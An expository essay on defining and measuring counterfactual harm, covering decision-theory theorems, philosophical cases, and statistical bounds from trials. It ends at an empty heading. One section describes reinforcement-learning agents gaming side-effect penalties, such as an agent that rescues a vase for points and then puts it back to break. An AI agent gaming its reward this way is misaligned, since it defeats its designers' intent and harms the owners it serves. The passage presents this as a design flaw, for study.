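Richens and colleagues prove that maximising a factual objective can become needlessly harmful when the way actions lead to outcomes changes. Their theorems assume that outcomes matter to the person, meaning that the best outcome under any one of the actions considered is better than the worst outcome under any other. A patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated would violate this assumption. When it holds for the baseline and one other action, some such change makes it needlessly harmful to maximise the person's own expected utility. When it holds for the baseline and two other actions, then for every factual objective, some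 such change makes maximising it needlessly harmful, even if the system retrains on data from the changed environment.

The two treatments show how the proof works. Suppose the hospital adds its extra penalty for deaths on treatment 2, and the software chooses treatment 1. Now imagine an environment in which the treatments' biological effects are swapped, so that treatment 1 causes the fatal allergic reactions. The survival rates do not change, so every set of records and every trial looks the same as before. The objective uses only this data, so its scores stay the same and the software still chooses treatment 1. Out of every hundred patients, treatment 1 now kills ten who would have lived untreated, while treatment 2, which is equally effective, would have killed none of them.

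Penalising treatment 1 instead would only move the problem back to the original environment. If the objective treats the two treatments as equal, the software may choose the harmful one in either environment. The general proof extends this argument to other utilities by keeping the outcome rates of every action fixed and changing only how often a person who does badly under one action would have done well under the baseline. This changes how much harm the action causes without changing its score.

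The proof compares actions other than the baseline, so it doesn't cover an objective that rewards choosing the baseline whatever happens. The baseline's harm is zero by definition, so a system with that objective causes neither harm nor benefit.

### How far the result reaches

The theorems show that a harmful change exists for each factual objective, but not how likely that change is. An exact swap of two drugs' biology that leaves every survival rate unchanged is a mathematical construction, and changes in real hospitals usually show up in the records. The theorems also assume that the objective stays fixed. If doctors discovered that treatment 1 had begun to cause allergic deaths, they could change the penalty, and the software would adjust.

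For a system that maximises the person's own utility, the result also depends on a tie. Such a system only chooses actions with the highest expected utility, so the harm can be needless only if a less harmful action has exactly the same expected utility. Breaking ties in favour of the less harmful treatment would avoid this, but the system would need to know about the harm. Near-ties are more worrying in practice. Suppose treatment 2 saved one more patient per thousand than treatment 1. A system maximising survival would switch to it, and about a hundred patients per thousand would die who would have lived untreated. Under the definition, this is not strictly harmful, because survival is slightly higher, but a system that gave harm a weight of just over 0.01 would stay with treatment 1.

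The swap is also a problem for the harm-averse system, which can choose correctly in both environments only if it has information about which one it is in. No trial of the treatments can provide that information. Richens and colleagues assume that the system has the true causal model, and suggest using an upper limit on the harm when it does not. The limit is the same for both treatments: at most 20 in every hundred patients die who would have lived untreated. Penalising this limit keeps the system from underestimating harm, but would not help it choose between the treatments. The advantage of a counterfactual objective therefore depends on outside knowledge, such as a laboratory finding about how each drug acts in the body.

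The theorems also assume this definition of harm. If harm meant a lower average utility than some available alternative, a system that maximised the person's expected utility could never cause harm. Beckers and colleagues use another counterfactual definition, under which an action can harm someone if it leaves her below a default level of utility and a different action would have left her better off. On their definition, treatment 1 harms some patients too, because most of those who die on it would have lived on treatment 2. Richens and colleagues disagree, saying that treatment 1 only fails to help those patients. They note that neither their decomposition nor their theorem about factual objectives holds under the other definition.

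## Which comparison is the right one when judging harm?

Richens and colleagues and Beckers and colleagues disagree about treatment 1 because they compare its results with different alternatives. The simplest counterfactual account compares what happened with what would have happened without the act. Philosophers have collected cases where this comparison seems to give the wrong answer, and the two formal definitions are partly attempts to handle them.

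### Deaths with a backup cause

Preemption occurs when one event causes an outcome that another event would otherwise have caused. In an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a moment later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive. The heart attack left him no worse off than he would otherwise have been, so on the simple account it did not harm him, although most people would say that it did.

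Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends the account by distinguishing harm in one respect from harm overall. A rescuer who breaks your leg while saving your life harms you in one respect but not overall. Similarly, the heart attack harmed Batman in one respect because it hurt, and in another because it belongs to a group of events, including the cannonball's flight, that together deprived him of his future. It did not harm him overall, because he was about to die anyway. If Batman had known this, he would have had little reason to care which of two equally painful deaths he got. An awkward consequence of this reply is that the cannonball also harmed Batman in one respect, even though it only hit his corpse, because it belongs to the same group of events.

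A case from Alastair Norcross is harder for the simple account. Knight is furious with a philosopher named Phil and chokes him. If Knight had not used what he has been learning about managing his anger, he would have torn Phil's arms off. On the simple account, the choking benefits Phil. Bradley objects that a person could then turn his assaults into benefits by becoming the sort of lunatic who would otherwise do something worse.

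Hanna agrees that this is the wrong answer if Knight acts freely. For free acts, he proposes comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had not acted on the same basic intention. Knight's basic intention was to hurt Phil. If Knight had not tried to hurt him at all, Phil would have been fine, so the choking harmed Phil. But if Knight had lost control and could only stop himself from dismembering Phil by choking him, Hanna keeps the original comparison and accepts that the choking was a benefit.

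This makes harm depend on the motive for an act that never took place. Suppose Knight choked Phil because Phil's voice annoyed him, and would otherwise have torn Phil's arms off because Phil had written a boring paper. The two acts now have different intentions behind them, so the choking is again compared with losing both arms and again counts as a benefit. But Knight's reason for wanting to tear Phil's arms off seems irrelevant to whether the choking harmed Phil.

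We could say instead that an act harms someone if the agent could have done something else that would have left that person better off. By this rule, Knight harmed Phil, because he could have left him alone. But almost anyone could make a stranger better off by giving her everything they own, so the rule also implies that each of us is harming an enormous number of people at every moment.

### Benefits that never arrive

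In Bradley's other well-known case, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the simple account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley thinks Batman merely failed to benefit him.

Hanna accepts that Batman harmed Robin and argues that this is less strange than it sounds. The Joker's meddling harmed Robin slightly, because it led to him losing a present. It had this effect only because Batman changed his mind, so Batman's change of mind harmed Robin too. But not every missed kindness counts as harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. Without that decision, he might have gone on dithering, and Robin would still have no Batmobile. Anyone who thinks a lost present is too trivial to be a harm can add a minimum size to the definition. Large lost gifts would still count,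 which Hanna thinks is correct.

Richens and colleagues handle the golf clubs example by choosing a baseline that fits the situation. If Alice has no obligation to give Bob her golf clubs, the natural baseline is that she keeps them, so keeping them does no harm. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the natural baseline is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him, even though he ends up without clubs in both cases.

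### People who would not otherwise have existed

Suppose a woman has a temporary illness, and her doctor says that any child she conceives this month will have a painful condition. If she waits three months, the child will be healthy. She doesn't wait, and she has a daughter who has the condition but whose life is still well worth living. If the woman had waited, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child, and her daughter would never have existed. The mother's choice seems to have wronged someone, yet it made nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

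One reply is to drop the comparison. On Elizabeth Harman's version of the causal account, which Richens and colleagues discuss, a person harms someone by causing her pain, disease, disability or death, whatever the alternative was. On this account, the mother harms her daughter, but the thief who takes half of a lottery prize does not harm the winner. Another reply is to accept that the mother harmed nobody and explain differently what was wrong with her choice, for example by saying that she should have preferred the happier of two possible children. That reply preserves the counterfactual account, but it means that acting well towards future people involves more than avoiding harm.

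### A default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues think two changes would solve most of these problems. They replace the but-for test with a theory of actual causation, which can handle backup causes. They also introduce a default utility, the level of well-being it is reasonable to expect for the person in the circumstances.

The causal part, which comes from earlier work by Halpern, has the form "the action rather than an alternative caused this outcome rather than another". It has three conditions:

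1. The action and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is some set of other facts, possibly empty, that we can hold fixed as they actually were, so that switching to the alternative action produces the other outcome.
3. The supposed cause contains nothing superfluous.

If we hold no facts fixed, the comparison is the but-for test. Holding some fixed lets us keep a backup cause inactive in the comparison if it never took effect in reality.

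An action then harms a person if it meets two conditions, and strictly harms her if it also meets a third for the same alternative action:

- *Default*: the person's utility is below the default level.
- *Causation*: the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than one that would have been better for her.
- *Strict harm*: if the agent had taken that alternative and we held nothing fixed, she would have been no worse off than she is.

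To apply this to Batman, we need a model that records how he dies. His heart stops if he has a heart attack. The cannonball kills him if it hits him while his heart is still beating. He is dead if his heart stops or the cannonball kills him.

If we remove the heart attack and hold nothing fixed, the cannonball kills him, so the heart attack fails the but-for test. But if we remove the heart attack and hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him. It also strictly harmed him, because the outcome without it, death by cannonball, would have been no worse. The cannonball did not harm him, because his heart had already stopped and he would have been dead without the cannonball whichever actual facts we held fixed.

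Comparing Robin's situation with a default explains why Batman doesn't harm him by keeping the golf clubs. Robin had no reason to expect a present, so his default is having no clubs, and he is no worse off than that. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and had received a new set every season, the default would include the clubs, and Batman would have harmed him by keeping them. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tips. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

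Judging harm requires the causal condition as well as a default. Suppose a patient would die now without surgery, and the best available surgery gives her a few more months. After a successful operation she is still much worse off than the default of being alive and healthy, but nothing anyone could have done would have left her better off, so the surgery did not harm her.

Knight strictly harms Phil on this definition, because leaving him alone was an available alternative. The default also means that we don't harm well-off strangers by keeping our belongings. But a stranger who is poor and ill may be well below any default based on a decent life, so everyone who could have helped her would meet both conditions for harm. We can avoid this by lowering her default. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for setting the default, and say that reasonable people may disagree about it, as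 they do about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life.

The definition doesn't solve the non-identity problem either. The daughter's health may be below the default of good health, but her only alternative was not existing, which was no better. We could get a verdict of harm by changing the date of conception while keeping the same child, but that combination is impossible.

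### The car that hits the fence

Beckers and colleagues apply their definition to a self-driving car. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead and will hit it in eight seconds. It can hand control to Bob, the driver, but the system allows drivers ten seconds to react. Instead the car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob much less badly than hitting the stationary vehicle would have. Bob says the car harmed him, and that if it had alerted him, he would have swerved around the vehicle and escaped unhurt.

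Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the vehicle, and let the default be 1. The manufacturer says that the car could only steer into the fence or do nothing. If it had done nothing, Bob would have hit the vehicle. But he did not hit it, and if we hold that fact fixed and suppose that the car did not steer into the fence, he would be uninjured. Steering into the fence therefore caused his injury and harmed him, but it did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have given him a utility of 0.

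Bob's complaint adds the option of alerting him. The verdict on strict harm then depends on whether he is right about his driving:

| Alternative to hitting the fence | Utility that would have followed | Utility with "did not hit the vehicle" held fixed | Harm? | Strict harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Alert Bob, who swerves in time | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Alert Bob, who is too slow | 0 | 1 | Yes | No |

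One alternative with a "yes" in the last column is enough for strict harm. The definition separates the two questions on which Bob and the manufacturer disagree: whether alerting him should count as an option, and what he would have done. It doesn't settle the dispute, and Beckers and colleagues don't claim that it does. Evidence about drivers' reactions can help answer the second question. The first is about how the manufacturer ought to have designed the car, because the car lacked the option only if the manufacturer chose not to give it one.

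Under the formula of Richens and colleagues, hitting the fence has a harm of zero compared with doing nothing. Compared with alerting Bob, it has a harm of 0.5 if he would certainly have swerved in time, or 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 if he had only a 30% chance of doing so.

### Default utility against default action

Beckers and colleagues object to measuring harm against a baseline action. In their example, a doctor prescribes a standard, reliable drug, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than her illness. If the baseline is to follow clinical guidelines, the doctor took the baseline action, and comparing that action with itself gives a harm of zero. Yet the drug clearly harmed the patient. Measuring harm against a default utility avoids this problem, because the drug caused her health to fall below the default.

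Richens and colleagues answer that the case involves two questions. We compare the drug with no treatment to find out whether it harmed her, and the harm is above zero. To find out whether the doctor treated her worse than the guidelines required, we compare the drug with the treatment in the guidelines, and the harm is zero. In their view, a question about harm is incomplete without a baseline, just as we can't say whether a drug is effective without saying what we are comparing it with.

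The baseline can also depend on a person's duties. Suppose a patient dies untreated, and treatment 1 would have given her a 60% chance of living. If her doctor should have given her treatment 1, that is the baseline, and the harm is 0.6. If a passer-by with no duty of care failed to treat her, the baseline is no treatment, and the harm is zero. Beckers and colleagues think this confuses harm with blame. They argue that a judgement of harm should be morally neutral, since forest fires harm people but have no duties. This is a fair criticism, but their own default utility depends on a similar kind of norm, because whether the waiter should expect a tip is a matter of custom.

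The two definitions give different verdicts on several other cases:

| Case | Beckers and colleagues | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Batman keeps a golf club that, unknown to him, would have scared off Robin's robber | Batman harmed Robin | Batman failed to benefit Robin |
| A thief takes Bob's money, and a friend replaces it | No harm | The theft harmed Bob |
| An officer leaves a drowning soldier in the river, and a sniper shoots the soldier | The officer harmed him | The officer failed to benefit him |

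In the golf club case, Beckers and colleagues accept that Batman harmed Robin but deny that this makes Batman blameworthy. In the theft case, they say that the thief did something wrong but that Bob is no worse off than the default.

The soldier example is more troublesome. Two snipers are watching the river. One will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But the first sniper did not shoot, and if we hold that fixed and suppose the officer attempted a rescue, the soldier lives. The officer's decision therefore caused the death and, if we read the definition literally, strictly harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues conclude that being an actual cause of a bad outcome is necessary for harm but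 not sufficient.

The same step produced the right answer about Batman's heart attack, so we cannot simply remove it. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that theories of actual causation have a general problem with cases that share a causal structure but prompt different intuitions. A common remedy is to add norms about how people ought to behave, but this would make the causal part of the definition less morally neutral than Beckers and colleagues want the concept of harm to be.

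Richens and colleagues deal with backups by letting whoever asks about harm choose which causal paths to include. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have, we can ask what Alice's act did to Bob directly, leaving out its effect on Eve, and conclude that it harmed him. They give two stories to show why the choice is necessary. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots him so that he dies quickly. The causal models are identical, but Alice seems to harm Bob only in the first story. Richens and colleagues get these answers by leaving out the path through Eve in the first story and including it in the second.

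Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to get the answer they want. They are right, because Richens and colleagues choose the path by consulting the intuition that the definition was supposed to explain. But the rival definition can separate the two stories only if we set different defaults for them. With the same default in both, Alice harms Bob in each story but strictly harms him in neither.

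The definitions also differ in how easy they are to use. To check for actual causation, a program may have to try every alternative action with every set of facts it could hold fixed. With 20 other variables, there are more than a million such sets for each alternative. Beckers and colleagues concede that the problem is intractable in general, but expect that policymakers can usually describe a situation with a few variables. Richens and colleagues reply that even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes, and that people use machine learning precisely where nobody can list all the possibilities. The baseline approach therefore has a serious practical advantage for software that makes decisions, though this advantage matters much less in an inquiry into a single accident.

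Suppose a hospital's software reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do on average, but misses an operable tumour that a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. His family compares his death with what would probably have happened if a doctor had read the scan. The hospital says that using the software was the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes that were possible under that policy. Beckers and colleagues describe this as a disagreement about the default utility. We could equally describe it as a disagreement about the baseline action, and neither definition of harm determines who is right.

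### Agents that act over time

Judging harm by an agent that takes many actions in a row also requires choosing when the comparison starts. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, worked on this problem between 2018 and 2020. They wanted an agent to do its task without disturbing the rest of its environment, so they subtracted a penalty for side effects from its reward. They defined a side effect as a difference between the actual state of the world and a baseline state, and they considered three baselines.

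The simplest comparison is with the starting state. This penalises the agent for every change, including changes that people make. A kitchen robot would lose points whenever somebody ate the food, so it would have an incentive to stop them from eating.

Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. With this baseline, the robot no longer loses points when people eat, but an agent can be rewarded for undoing its own good work. Suppose a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it falls off the end. The agent gets 1 point for taking the vase off the belt, and loses 0.5 if the vase ends up in a different state than it would have if the agent had done nothing. Since the vase would have broken, the agent scores highest by taking it off the belt, collecting the point, and then putting it back to break.

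The third baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Taking the vase off the belt still incurs a penalty of 0.5, because the vase would otherwise have broken. But once it is off, doing nothing would keep it safe, so putting it back incurs another penalty of 0.5.

| Baseline | Score if the vase stays off the belt | Score if the agent puts it back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 1 | 0.5 |
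| Inaction since the start | 0.5 | 1 |
| Inaction at each step | 0.5 | 0 |

Using inaction at each step as the baseline causes problems in other cases. If a self-driving car does nothing on a winding road, it crashes at the next bend. A penalty for departing from that baseline therefore treats every turn of the wheel as a large side effect, because steering prevents the crash that inaction would have caused.

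These penalties go wrong partly because they count every difference, good or bad. Counterfactual harm counts only differences for the worse, so it would not penalise the car for steering or the agent for saving the vase. But the choice of baseline would still matter. If the baseline were the agent doing nothing from the start, breaking the rescued vase would not count as harming its owner, because the vase would have broken anyway. This is another case of preemption, in which the agent's own inaction is the backup cause.

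### Whether there is anything to compare with

Bradley found that every account of harm he examined failed, and concluded that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" that philosophers should replace with better-behaved concepts. Richens and colleagues partly do this by replacing the question of whether an act harmed someone with the question of how much worse off it left her than a stated alternative would have. Beckers and colleagues object that this leaves the original question unanswered. They also have a practical reason for keeping the ordinary concept, since legislators use it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law contained more than 25 references to harm.

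Other philosophers doubt that there is a fact about what would have happened. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, imagine Ruth, who plans to toss a coin at the next junction to decide which way to drive. One road probably leads to treasure, and the other to kidnap and slavery. She dies before she gets there. If treasure would have made the rest of her life worth 5 and slavery would have made it worth −5, her death was either a harm of 5 or a benefit of 5, but no fact determines which. Pitcovski and Peet think we can accept this indeterminacy. The formula of Richens and colleagues still applies. If each road was equally likely, the expected harm and the expected benefit are both 2.5.

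They are more worried about a problem from quantum mechanics. On some interpretations, almost anything has a tiny chance of happening. Suppose a man dies at 20. In most of the ways his life might have continued, it would have been worth living, with values of 2, 4 or 6. But in a very few, a freak quantum event would have damaged his brain and left him in agony, with a value of −10. If all these continuations are equally close to what actually happened, his death is somewhere between a harm of 6 and a benefit of 10. The same reasoning applies to nearly every event, so almost nothing would definitely harm anyone.

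Pitcovski and Peet argue that ignoring freak possibilities fails as a solution when the freak event is what actually happened. Suppose a woman drinks poison and, by a fluke, it cures her of a disease. Drinking it benefited her. But if she had not drunk it, we would have ignored the fluke and said that the poison would have killed her, so not drinking it would have been a benefit too. Drinking the poison and not drinking it would each benefit her compared with the other, which is odd.

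Weighting the possibilities by their probabilities greatly reduces the first of these problems. If the chance of agony is one in a billion and the three ordinary lives are equally likely, the expected harm of the young man's death is about 4 and the expected benefit is almost zero. That seems sensible, though it measures how bad the death was on average rather than what he in particular lost.

In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, Adam Wingårdh objects that there is usually no fact about whether the victim would have been better off. This objection applies to ordinary cases as well as special ones. He thinks objections based on cases like the heart attack have limited force, because they show only that the account gets a few unusual cases wrong.

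If Wingårdh is right, the formal definitions have a problem too. Structural causal models rest on the assumption that there is a fact about how a person would have fared under the baseline, so any probability represents uncertainty about that fact. A modeller could drop this assumption and let the baseline outcome remain a matter of chance even when the background is completely known. The formula of Richens and colleagues would still produce a number, but because there would be no fact about which life the person would have had, the number would be her average shortfall against the lives she might have had.

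## Can harm be measured when only one outcome is ever seen?

A randomised trial cannot reveal how many patients a treatment harms, but its results do limit the number. When the outcome is simply recovery or death, patients are of four kinds. Some always recover, some never recover, some recover only if treated, and some recover only if left alone. Call their shares A, N, B (for benefit) and H (for harm). The trial measures two recovery rates:

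- without treatment, p0 = A + H
- with treatment, p1 = A + B

Subtracting p0 from p1 gives B − H, so the trial determines the average effect. But the two rates, plus the fact that the four shares add up to 1, are not enough to determine each share. Suppose we replace one patient who always recovers and one who never does with one whom the treatment saves and one whom it kills. Both recovery rates stay the same, but the treatment now harms one more person.

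There are limits to how often we can make this swap. Harmed patients all recover untreated, so H cannot exceed p0. They all die if treated, so H cannot exceed 1 − p1. And because H = p0 − p1 + B, and B cannot be negative, H is at least p0 − p1. Therefore

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ H ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1).

With recovery rates of 50% and 80%, the share harmed is between 0 and 20%. The table shows three populations that would produce these rates. The first two rows are treatments 1 and 2 from the earlier example.

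| Harmed | Saved | Always recover | Never recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 0% |

The range is sometimes narrow enough to be useful. If 99% of treated patients recover, the treatment harms at most 1% of them. But with the inert and reversing treatments described earlier, half the patients recover in each arm, so the range is 0 to 50%. According to *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025), the bounds tend to be uninformative under plausible assumptions when outcomes have more than two levels.

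### Dividing patients into groups

We can often narrow the range with covariates, which are facts recorded about people before treatment, such as age or blood test results. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that the tightest possible bounds come from applying the formula to each group of people with the same covariate values and averaging the results.

Suppose a blood test divides the patients in our example into two equal groups. In the first group, recovery falls from 90% without treatment to 75% with it. In the second, it rises from 10% to 85%. The overall rates are still 50% and 80%. But the treatment harms between 15% and 25% of the first group and between 0% and 10% of the second. It therefore harms between 7.5% and 17.5% of all patients.

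The lower bound is now above zero because the treatment makes one group worse off on average. Covariates can be used to prove harm only when they reveal such a group, and a doctor who compared average outcomes within each group would already stop treating the people with the worrying test result. Kallus shows that if every group gets the option that is better for it on average, the data are always consistent with nobody doing better on the other option.

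The calculation requires data from a trial, or from records in which treatment depended only on the recorded covariates and every kind of person sometimes received each option. The people studied must also resemble those who will be treated. Even then, the share harmed can be determined exactly only in extreme cases, where everyone in a group has the same outcome under one of the options.

Kallus applies the method to an experiment with unemployed people in France, who received standard benefits, counselling from a public provider or counselling from a private one. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raised the average employment rate, and without covariates the lower bound on harm was zero. With covariates, the lower bound was above zero even after allowing for sampling error, so some people would have found work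 with private counselling but not public. The same was true of switching from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. The covariates predicted employment poorly, so the ranges stayed wide, and the method cannot identify which individuals would lose out.

### Assuming that treatment never hurts

Researchers can get an exact answer by assuming monotonicity, which means that the treatment harms nobody. H is then zero, and the share of people saved equals the average effect. The assumption may be reasonable for an appointment reminder letter, but not for a drug that can cause allergic reactions.

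Doctors often assume, without noticing, that a treatment never kills anyone. They calculate its "number needed to treat", meaning how many people must take it to prevent one death, as 1 divided by the average effect. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, point out that this is correct only under that assumption. If a treatment saves 49% of patients and kills 21%, the average effect is 28%, so this calculation gives about 3.6 patients per death prevented. In fact the treatment saves about one in every two patients and kills about one in every five.

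Data on people who choose whether to be treated can sometimes refute the assumption that a treatment never hurts anyone. If the assumption holds, a population left to choose cannot do better than it would if everyone were treated, because treating the people who declined could not have hurt them. It also cannot do worse than if nobody were treated. A treatment can pass this test and still kill some people, because the lives it saves can offset those deaths in the totals.

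### Adding data on what people choose

Mueller and Pearl show that researchers can learn much more than this from people's choices by combining them with trial results. In their invented trial of a drug for a deadly disease, about 49% of both men and women survive with the drug, and 21% survive without it. After the drug is approved, a survey finds that 70% of each sex choose to take it. Among men, 70% survive in both the group that chose the drug and the group that declined it. Among women, 27% of those who chose it survive, compared with 70% of those who declined.

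If a person responds to the drug in the same way whether they chose it or a researcher assigned it, we can work out how each group would have fared under the option it did not choose. In the trial, 21% of men survive without the drug. Men who would decline it make up 30% of all men, and 70% of that group survive without it. Since 70% of 30% is 21%, they account for all the men who survive without the drug, so no man who would choose it survives without it. Similarly, 49% of men survive with the drug. Men who would choose it make up 70% of all men, and 70% of that group survive with it, which accounts for the whole 49%. So no man who would decline the drug survives with it. The same subtraction for women completes the table.

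| Group | Share of that sex | Survive with drug | Survive without drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who choose it | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who decline it | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Women who choose it | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who decline it | 30% | 100% | 70% |

Among men, the drug saves 70% of those who choose it, or 49% of all men. It would kill 70% of those who decline it, or 21% of all men. Among women, it saves 27% of those who choose it and would save 30% of those who decline it, or about 28% of all women. It harms no women. Mueller and Pearl's longer formula amounts to treating a person's choice as a covariate and applying the simple bounds to each group.

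They conclude that a woman should not hesitate to take the drug, while a man faces a 21% risk of dying from it. But that 21% applies to a man whose preference is unknown. Every man the drug would kill already declines it, so 70% of men survive when they choose for themselves, compared with 49% if all of them took it. Only 40% of women survive when they choose for themselves, compared with 49% if all of them took it. There is a separate dispute over whether a doctor needs the cross-world percentages to act on this, or only the survival rates in the table.

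The answer is exact only because the table contains so many zeros and a 100%. If 60% of the men who chose each option in the survey had survived, instead of 70%, the share of men harmed could be anywhere from 11% to 21%. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) also gives a variant of the example in which the combined data give a range instead of an exact answer.

The method also requires the trial and the survey to cover the same population. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, because trials recruit patients by strict health criteria and taking part can change how people respond. A difference between the two populations would affect the result of the subtraction and could be mistaken for evidence of harm.

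### Asking before tossing the coin

Researchers could avoid relying on a separate survey by asking each patient in the trial which option they would choose, and then assigning the treatment at random anyway. They could then measure directly how patients who wanted to decline the drug fare when they get it, which is a counterfactual quantity because these patients would not have taken the drug by choice.

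Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, work out which other counterfactual quantities experimenters can measure in this way. They call a quantity realizable if an experimenter can draw samples from it without going back in time to put the same person through a different condition. Given a causal graph (a diagram of which variables affect which) and the actions available to the experimenter, their algorithm determines whether a quantity is realizable.

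Experimenters can sometimes also change what one part of a process receives while leaving the rest alone. Suppose an employer's software screens applications before a manager reads them. A researcher could change the name on the copy given to the software but leave the real name on the manager's copy. This would show how the decision turns out when the changed name affects only the screening.

The probability that a patient would die if treated and live if not still cannot be measured, because that would require seeing both outcomes for the same patient. In Mueller and Pearl's example, asking patients for their preference would give the survival rates for each group, but the share harmed within a group would still be known only to within a range unless one of the rates was 0 or 100%. The results would also depend on patients accurately reporting what they would do. The algorithm also requires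 the right causal graph, which is often unknown, as it is in tests of fairness.

### Which comparisons can data support?

A hospital may be able to work out which policy is better without knowing how many patients a treatment harms. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2026) ask when this is possible. A loss is a number that measures how bad a decision was. An ordinary loss depends only on the decision and its outcome, while a counterfactual loss can also depend on what would have happened under other decisions.

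They prove that the difference in average loss between any two policies is identifiable exactly when the loss is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on the decision and only one potential outcome. The sum can also include a term that depends on all the outcomes together, as long as that term is the same for every decision and so cancels when we compare policies. The proof assumes that past decisions depended only on recorded covariates and that every option had some chance of being chosen.

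The patient swap shows why additivity matters. Suppose one patient recovers whether or not they are treated, and another recovers in neither case. If we replace them with one patient whom the treatment saves and one whom it kills, the data don't change. So we can learn from the data whether treating is better only if the swap also leaves the difference in loss between treating and not treating unchanged.

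The harm penalty of Richens and colleagues fails this test. If survival is worth 1, the baseline is no treatment and the weight on harm is λ, then treating the saved patient gains 1 and treating the harmed patient loses 1 + λ, a net loss of λ. Treating the two patients they replaced would have made no difference. For any positive λ, the comparison therefore depends on how many real patients are saved or harmed by treatment rather than unaffected by it, which no trial can reveal. In Koch and Imai's framework, a loss passes the test only if killing a patient who would have lived counts the same as failing to save one who could have lived.

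When there are only two options, every additive loss ranks policies in the same way as some ordinary loss. Suppose a doctor counts each death as 1, or as 1.5 if the other option would have prevented it. Treating a patient whom the treatment saves then avoids a loss of 1.5, and treating one whom it kills adds 1.5. For other patients, the loss is the same either way. The better policy is therefore the one with fewer deaths, as it would be if the doctor ignored counterfactuals and counted every death as 1.5. In general, the difference in additive loss between the two options is one term for the outcome with treatment minus another for the outcome without it. An ordinary loss can include the same two terms by assigning each to the option that produces that outcome.

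With three or more options, an additive loss can make the choice between two of them depend on what would happen under a third. Koch and Imai use the example of a judge who can release a defendant before trial, release them under supervision or detain them. The judge might regret detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. Suppose the loss is 10 for a crime, 1 for supervision and 2 for detention, plus 2 for regret each time the judge detains such a person. In towns A and B, 20% of defendants would offend under supervision and none in detention. If released, 40% would offend in town A and 90% in town B.

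| Average loss | Release | Supervise | Detain, ignoring regret | Detain, with regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Town B | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2.2 |

With regret included, supervision is best in town A and detention is best in town B. No single ordinary loss could produce both rankings, because supervision and detention each have the same outcomes in the two towns. The towns differ only in what would happen after release, which is not one of the two options being compared. The judge can still calculate the regret from data, because it depends on only one potential outcome.

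A judge might also want an extra penalty for releasing someone who then commits a crime that supervision would have prevented. That penalty depends on two outcomes for the same person, so it cannot generally be computed from the data. It can be if supervision never causes anyone to offend. In town A, 60% of defendants would then never offend, 20% would offend only if released and 20% would offend unless detained. Koch and Imai prove that under this kind of monotonicity, every counterfactual loss is additive when outcomes are yes-or-no.

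### An aid that leaves out the right answer

In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez use a similar assumption to estimate how often their decision aid causes harm. The aid makes experts choose from a short list of answers. If the list omits the right answer, an expert who would have been right alone will be wrong. If the list includes it, they assume that an expert who would have been right alone will still be right. The aid therefore causes harm only when the expert would have been right alone and the list omits the right answer. Designers can estimate the share of such cases from experts' unaided answers before anyone uses the aid.

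No experiment can check that assumption, because it compares two answers by the same person to the same question. The researchers therefore also consider a weaker version, under which accuracy does not fall on average when the list gets shorter but keeps the right answer. Experiments can test this version, but it gives a range for the amount of harm instead of a single figure. When the list includes the right answer, the aid can harm no more people than it helps, and it can help only people who would have been wrong alone.

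Suppose people working alone would classify 77 of 100 images correctly, and the aid's list of answers omits the right one for three of those 77 images and two of the other 23. Under the strong assumption, the aid causes three errors. Under the weak one, it causes between three and 24. The upper figure adds the 21 images that people would have misclassified alone and whose right answer is on the list. The researchers say the range is often large in practice too.

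The researchers tested the method on noisy photographs that people sorted into 16 categories. One dataset had 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone, and another had 194,407 answers from 2,751 people using lists. They used a tenth of the images to find settings that kept harm below 1% or 5%, and the rest to check the results. Every setting that shortened the lists caused some harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded the 1% limit. These main results use the strong assumption, so the true harm could be higher. The trade-off between accuracy and harm might also differ for doctors making a diagnosis.

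### A treatment policy that penalises harm

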